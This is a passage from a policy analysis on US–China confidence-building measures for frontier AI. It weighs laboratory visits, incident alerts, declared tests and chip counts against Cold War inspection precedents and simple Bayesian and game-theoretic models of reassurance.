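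China has no equivalent yet, because its rules don't give an independent outsider a continuing place inside a laboratory, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Its regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public, which American officials mostly cannot do. Washington would therefore have to put its questions to Chinese officials at a time when it was accusing their government of tolerating theft.

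### The copying dispute

On 8 September, less than three weeks before the summit, the United States accused six Chinese companies of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, report the claim that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through many channels to avoid detection, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

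Beijing rejected all of the US charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to stop smearing China. The Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). The two governments seem to disagree as much about which copying is legitimate as about how much of it happened.

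Distillation doesn't require a visit, which weakens the reasonable objection that the United States shouldn't invite a government it suspects of the practice. A developer needs large numbers of a model's answers, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out that it doesn't need the source code or parameters. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories targeted models already on general release. Refusing visits would have prevented none of this, and a chip count or a safety briefing would have added almost nothing to what the companies could collect remotely.

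The objection is stronger for a supervised test of an unreleased model, because nobody can buy that model's answers. Forty tasks with ten attempts each would produce 400 worked solutions to difficult problems, and a rival could learn from them. This is another reason to show visitors only whether each attempt passed or failed. A careless host might also reveal training methods or other information that never appears in a model's answers.

 

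Letting Americans search a Chinese company's training data for text that Claude or GPT wrote, to settle the charge itself, would be a bad way to start the visits. The company would have to open one of its main assets, and the result would still be ambiguous. AI-written text is all over the internet, so finding some in the data wouldn't prove that the company had collected it covertly.

The politics of a visit may matter more than the technical risk. The Center for American Progress wants the dialogue to avoid spending all its time on distillation and export controls, but also says that American companies have every right to guard their proprietary technology. The Shenzhen summit in November took place amid the abrupt resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,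 tech disputes linger*. An American politician who approved a Chinese visit to a laboratory that month would have had to defend the decision at length.

### A neutral country or international staff

An international body, rather than the rival state, could make the visits. Before the Beijing summit in May, OpenAI backed a US-led international AI body that would include China. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, as a possible model, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). White House officials had already expressed reservations about global governance of AI. China has meanwhile launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, so the two governments would first have to agree on which organization to use.

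International staff would ease the fear that visitors report straight to a rival's developers. Some of that fear would remain, because inspectors have nationalities and some may go home to jobs in the industry. States can turn down individual IAEA inspectors, and they would probably insist on a similar right before admitting inspectors to any AI laboratory. The inspectors could also report less than they see. In a supervised test, for instance, they might tell both governments only whether the model had stayed below an agreed threshold.

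*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Cameras could replace some visits to a data centre, but they would give outsiders a permanent view of it. A company that can tolerate a two-day visit may well object to permanent surveillance, particularly if nobody has yet agreed on a limit for the cameras to monitor.

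A neutral country could host the test instead. Each government would send a model to, say, Singapore or Switzerland, where local technicians would run the same tasks on both. Neither side would have to admit foreigners to its own buildings, and neither could tamper with the machines on its own. But both would have to send their model's weights abroad, which for an unreleased model is riskier than letting a visitor into a meeting room. The new US rule on chips in other countries could also be an obstacle if a Chinese company wanted to run its model on American hardware there.

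The neutral site therefore makes most sense for models that anyone can already download, because their weights are not secret. For secret models, it would be safer to leave the weights where they are and bring the international staff to them. A chip count could begin without either arrangement. A government could invite a few foreign technicians to one civilian data centre, let them check 300 identifiers and an electricity meter, and see whether the other government offered the same in return.

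## What makes openness reassure a rival and what makes it look like spying

A team inspecting a tank brigade under the Vienna Document learns much of what a spy photographing the same brigade would learn. The inspection can still reassure both sides because the two governments have agreed on what the team may look at, the host has some control over how the team conducts the inspection, and most of what the team learns is useful only for judging whether an attack is coming. If any of these conditions fails, the host has good reason to treat the inspectors as spies.

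Governments have often wanted intelligence from openness measures as well as reassurance. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (Hughes, 2024) reproduces the aims NATO set in October 1983, shortly before the Stockholm talks. NATO wanted to make it harder for Eastern countries to keep secrets, which gave the Soviet Union some grounds for complaining about espionage. It also wanted rules that the East would find hard to obey while preparing an effective attack. Such rules can reassure a rival because a state that isn't planning an attack can easily obey them.

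### How much an acceptance reveals

When a state agrees to open a base or exchange data, its rival learns something before anyone visits. Let p be the rival's belief that the state is benign, b the chance that a benign state would accept the offer, and h the chance that a hostile one would. By Bayes' rule, the rival's belief after an acceptance should be:

p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × h)

If a rival starts with even odds that a state is benign (p = 0.5), and a benign state would accept an offer 90% of the time and a hostile state 30% of the time, an acceptance raises the rival's belief in benign intent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the hostile state would accept 80% of the time, the belief rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, and the rival learns almost nothing. The benign state behaves the same way in both cases, so how much its acceptance reassures the rival depends on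 how likely a hostile state would be to accept the same offer.

Hostile states can have good reasons to accept confidence-building measures, such as wanting to look at the other side's forces or hoping that talks will slow its weapons programmes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that commentators often treat arms negotiations as a sign of growing cooperation, although the states may be pursuing stability or military advantage. Russian officers were still inspecting Latvian forces under the Vienna Document a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

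### Costs that only a hostile state minds

To tell benign states from hostile ones, a rival therefore needs offers that the two would answer differently. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A reassuring gesture has to be risky enough to put off a state that doesn't much value cooperation.

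In an example simpler than Kydd's model, a government is deciding whether to open a site to its rival. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will reciprocate and a 40% chance that the rival will exploit what it learns. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 points to a peaceful government but only 4 to an aggressive one, which would rather win.

| Loss if the rival exploits the opening | Peaceful government | Aggressive government | What the rival learns |
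|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Opens the site | Opens the site | Nothing |
| 9 points | Opens the site | Keeps it closed | That the government is peaceful |
| 20 points | Keeps it closed | Keeps it closed | Nothing |

With these numbers, opening the site distinguishes the two governments only if the possible loss is between 6 and 15 points. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This is useful evidence about the model's logic, though the participants had far less at stake than governments do.

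Jervis's argument seems to lead the other way. He expects states to cooperate more readily when they lose little by being cheated, which favours measures that expose as little as possible. On Kydd's account, however, a gesture that exposes nothing may not prove anything. Negotiators can partly satisfy both by choosing measures that mainly burden a hostile state. Six weeks' notice of an exercise reduces an honest army's flexibility somewhat, but it deprives an attacker of surprise. Publishing a list of faults in a country's air defences would be dangerous without being especially reassuring, because it would harm an honest state and an aggressive one about equally.

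Recent proposals for the United States and China also sort gestures by cost, but they mean political cost. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, recommends starting with steps that carry little of it at home, such as an American restatement of support for a peaceful settlement over Taiwan and a Chinese show of willingness to use military communication lines. A hostile American government could restate the existing Taiwan policy as easily as a friendly one. China answering the telephone during a crisis would be better evidence, because it has often refused to do so. Washington would probably learn the most from greater Chinese openness about planned military operations, which Freeman rates as a high-cost step.

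A gesture that requires sacrifice can also backfire. *US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) warns that the rival may read it as weakness and the public at home may see it as appeasement. The paper therefore recommends that each side answer the other's concrete steps with steps of its own.

### Too little openness and too much

Visitors learn from what they see as well as from the invitation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to watch it. The rival must see enough that it would probably catch the state cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement can satisfy both sides. The CIA described the same problem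 in a 1951 report on disarmament. More thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets.

Coe and Vaynman write about arms control, where inspectors check an agreed limit. A confidence-building measure usually has no such limit, so the minimum openness is whatever would change the rival's estimate of an attack. The maximum works the same way for arms control and confidence-building measures.

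Suppose a military factory has ten halls, one of which might hide missiles for a surprise attack. The rival will be reassured only if its inspectors have at least a 60% chance of finding any missiles, so they must see at least six halls. In each hall, they also learn something about the factory's defences, which raises the rival's chance of destroying it in a war by two percentage points. The host can accept a rise of no more than 15 points, so it can open at most seven halls. Opening six or seven halls would therefore suit both sides.

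| Situation | Fewest halls the rival needs | Most halls the host can open | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hall reveals 2 points | 6 | 7 | Yes, on 6 or 7 |
| Each hall reveals 4 points | 6 | 3 | No |
| Each hall reveals 4 points, but satellites rule out five halls | 3 | 3 | Yes, on 3 |
| The host covers equipment, so each hall reveals 1 point | 6 | 10 | Yes, on 6 to 10 |

In the second row, more goodwill wouldn't help, because any number of halls is either too few to satisfy the rival or too many for the host to accept. The last two rows show the main solutions, which are for the rival to learn more without entering or for the host to reduce what each visit reveals.

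The minimum level of monitoring also rises with what a state could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret bombs matter more when the other side has none. Their model implies that the two states could always agree if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

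Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and anyone near the shipyard could see it. They failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so governments would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how short it was of military supplies. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to protect France from a German attack, and inspections would have alarmed the French by showing how little that promise was worth.

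The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how a better inspection procedure can make agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms because they might learn about American radar, stealth technology and manufacturing. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans suggested access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that this check might miss some violations, but they judged it informative enough and much safer than inspections at any site.

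Iraq is the clearest example of a case where inspectors could not check for weapons without also learning how the regime protected its leader. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough for secret laboratories. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

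American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If a disarmed Iraq would have refused access 10% of the time and an armed one 95%, a refusal would have been strong evidence, lowering the chance that Iraq had disarmed from 50% to about 10%. But a disarmed dictator who feared a coup might have refused 80% of the time, in which case a refusal would have lowered the chance only to about 46%.

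Coe and Vaynman reject the older explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, because the available evidence contradicts it. They also argue that, without the danger to his regime, full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That claim is less certain because it assumes that Washington would have stopped trying to overthrow him once it was sure he had disarmed.

### The cases side by side

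The table compares these two cases with the earlier ones. The entries on what leaks are judgements, because no government publishes an estimate of what it lost.

| Case | What the host shows | Who chooses place and time | Same rules for both sides? | Limits on collection | Who receives the data | Value of what leaks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document inspections | Troops and equipment in the field | Visitors, up to a yearly quota | Yes | Escorts; closed sensitive points | All participants | Low | Routine for decades; Russia suspended its data exchange in 2023 |
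| Open Skies | Bases and forces from the air | Visitors, up to a yearly quota | Yes | Sensors that the host inspects | Visitors, host and any member that asks | Moderate; disputed | About 1,500 flights by 2019; United States and Russia left |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Behaviour of ships and aircraft | Nobody; crews meet at sea | Yes | None beyond safe conduct | The two navies | Very low | Fewer incidents; talks survived crises |
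| Missile-launch notices | Date, launch area and target area | Sender | Yes | Vague about submarine positions | The two governments | Low | No reported break since 1988 |
| Nuclear test measurements, 1988 | Size of an explosion | Both, in advance | Yes | No view inside the bomb | Both teams | Low | Treaty in force in 1990 |
| INF factory checks | Whether a missile is of a banned type | Both, in the treaty | Yes | Sensor that hides other details | The two governments | Low | Agreement in 1987; treaty later abandoned |
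| US–China weapons laboratory visits | Test site; later, storage of nuclear material | Host | No | Loose at first, tight later | Each side's scientists and officials | High in the early years | Ended after spying charges |
| Visits to biological sites, 1991–94 | Suspected weapons laboratories | Visitors, but hosts closed rooms | Formally | Disputed | Visitors' own governments | High for companies | Broke down |
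| Inspections in Iraq | Suspected weapons sites and palaces | Inspectors | No | Few that Iraq trusted | Inspectors, and through them the CIA | Very high | Obstruction, then war |

In the cases that lasted or led to agreement, the host mostly showed something its rival feared and could do so without revealing its other secrets. Announcing a missile's planned target area, for example, reveals little about how its engine works. Open Skies is a partial exception, because a photograph that shows an army in its barracks also shows where to aim. Members tolerated this for nearly two decades, probably because the largest powers already had similar pictures from satellites.

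The two sides usually shared control over how information was collected. Visitors under the Vienna Document and Open Skies chose where to look, while the host could restrict what they saw or inspect their equipment. The launch notices and the 1988 measurements were exceptions, since the sender or host decided nearly everything, but they were still credible because the other side could compare them with readings from its own instruments. The Western biologists in Russia had no independent readings to use instead when their hosts denied them access.

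Under Open Skies, limits on equipment protected host countries better than promises about how a rival would use the data, because a host could check the camera but not what happened to the photographs. Having an international body carry out inspections doesn't remove this problem. The CIA used UN inspectors' visits to Iraq to gather intelligence.

Equal rules seem to be necessary for reassurance more often than they are sufficient. Neither of the two openly unequal arrangements in the table survived, but the visits to biological sites also failed, even though they were reciprocal. Equal rules can also affect states unequally, which is why China is wary of safety rules that would make American surveillance flights near its coast less risky.

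A shared record also helps, but it needn't be public. Both sides hold the same Open Skies photographs and launch notices, so they can limit any argument to what the records mean. The American and Soviet navies kept their yearly review secret and may have been franker as a result. After the visits to biological sites, each team reported only to its own government.

These features make openness less likely to look like spying. They can't make an aggressive state peaceful, and the Vienna Document had most of them when Russia invaded Ukraine. The table may also overstate their effect, because most of its arrangements between Moscow and the West date from 1987 to 1992, when relations were improving and a badly designed measure might have succeeded too.

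### Do the measures cause trust or follow it?

Sceptics think governments agree to confidence-building measures after relations have improved, and that the measures then get credit for the improvement. Desjardins argues in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004) that supporters have oversold them. She thinks they take as much painstaking negotiation, and can fail as easily, as other ways of managing relations between states. She has also criticised relabelling all kinds of cooperation as confidence-building, which she fears may lead states to develop the process at the expense of security.

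The order of events in Europe gives the sceptics considerable support. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, points out that West Germany signed treaties renouncing force with the Soviet Union and Poland, and the four occupying powers settled the status of Berlin, before the Helsinki rules of 1975. Moscow accepted much stricter rules only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Fisher concludes that nobody has clearly shown that the measures caused the change in East–West relations. They may have changed how each side saw the other, strengthened a change already under way, or made little difference.

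Hughes finds little sign that the European participants came to believe in each other's good intentions. He attributes this partly to negotiators confusing confidence with security and focusing on what a rival could do rather than what it intended. They also competed over the terms, which left gaps. In 1989, for example, critics complained that Soviet troops were exercising under unit names that didn't match their peacetime ones, so observers struggled to tell which units were taking part.

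The best evidence on the other side comes from the early 1980s, when relations were bad. *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (Kosaka, 2026) describes how the participants agreed in September 1983 to hold the Stockholm talks, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. When the talks opened in January 1984, every other East–West arms negotiation had stopped. The American and Soviet foreign ministers met there. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, later recalled that this brought "a certain element of optimism into the otherwise gloomy picture".

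This shows that rivals can start talking about such measures in a crisis, but not that they can reach agreement in one, since the Stockholm agreement came in September 1986, eighteen months after Gorbachev took office. Kosaka adds that it was the first arms control agreement to include on-site inspection and that it prepared the way for the INF Treaty and several others. The order of events fits the claim about later treaties, but it would be the same if Gorbachev's change of policy had produced all of these agreements.

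Experience in other regions makes the strictest version of the sceptics' argument hard to defend. European states had largely accepted each other's borders before 1975, but Fisher notes that India and Pakistan, and several countries in the Middle East, adopted modest measures without having done so. They did not need good relations, but both sides must have wanted to avoid an unintended war. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the technical design of an arms control agreement matters only once both sides are open to having one.

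The two explanations can also both be true, because a measure can follow a change in one government's intentions and still cause its rival to notice the change. For decades the Soviet Union had rejected on-site inspections as espionage. To use invented numbers, if an unreformed Soviet government had a 10% chance of accepting inspections and a reforming one had a 60% chance, a Western government that thought reform was 50% likely should have raised its estimate to about 86% after the Soviets accepted. Lundin interprets the inspections similarly. There were too few to prevent a surprise attack, and in his view they mattered mainly because they created confidence that states intended to keep their commitments.

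The sceptics' case is also much weaker against measures that prevent accidents. A radar officer who has been notified of a missile test is less likely to mistake it for an attack, even if he thinks the other government is hostile. The United States and Russia have kept exchanging launch notices through the war in Ukraine, even though their relations have not improved.

### Incident alerts, declared tests and laboratory visits

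For AI, the formula's "benign" state can also represent one that keeps its systems under control, and its "hostile" state can represent one that is careless with them.

Incident alerts do well on this test if they arrive early. Suppose a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent would warn the affected country before anyone there noticed 70% of the time, while a government using the agent for a deliberate attack would do so 10% of the time. An early warning then raises the victim's estimate that the event was an accident from 50% to about 88%. Once the victim has complained, both governments have a motive to call it an accident. If the honest government does so 95% of the time and the attacker 60%, the same message raises the estimate only to about 61%. Early or late, the alert gives away little when the victim already has the intrusion in its logs.

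Declarations about testing are safe to make, but most of them don't show which developers are careful, because a careless developer can write down a test method about as easily as a careful one. A declaration would reveal more if the government published its danger threshold before the test and the company then visibly delayed or restricted any model that crossed it. Any company that did this would lose some sales, and a careless company, which cares more about avoiding that loss, would have to accept it or break a public promise. This doesn't help with models that the company never releases, because outsiders can't see whether it has restricted their use.

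The subject of a test can matter as much as the method. According to Lonergan, China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to its regime and to the Communist Party. China might therefore resist exchanging test questions that touch on its politics, much as Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam's palaces, though the stakes would be much lower. Questions about hacking or chemical weapons would avoid this problem.

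Visits to laboratories and data centres are the hardest to get right, because a count of chips reveals too little to reassure a rival and detailed logs may reveal too much. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs. The computers used for those runs may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so records that confirm a run's size could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

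Daley proposes that designers aim for "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should separate the agreed answer from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the equipment has collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did something close to this for missiles. Nobody knows whether it can work for AI computing against a determined government, though Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks.

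*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new monitoring tools can make agreements harder to reach if they also improve espionage. AI may make this problem unusually severe, because a rival could store harmless-looking records of power use or chip failures and analyse them years later with a better model. This is a reason to delete the raw data in front of both sides after each visit and keep only the agreed result.

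The two countries also have different reasons to want visits. During the Cold War, the United States pressed for inspections partly because the Soviet Union was closed but could already learn a great deal about the United States. With frontier models the positions are partly reversed, since Americans can download many of the leading Chinese models but the best American ones can't be downloaded. China would therefore probably learn more from an exchange of visits, and the United States would have more to protect. A government that thinks it is about to win has little reason to show its rival how close it is, and Daley thinks states will trade warnings only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

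Even with a good monitoring device, politicians would still have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.
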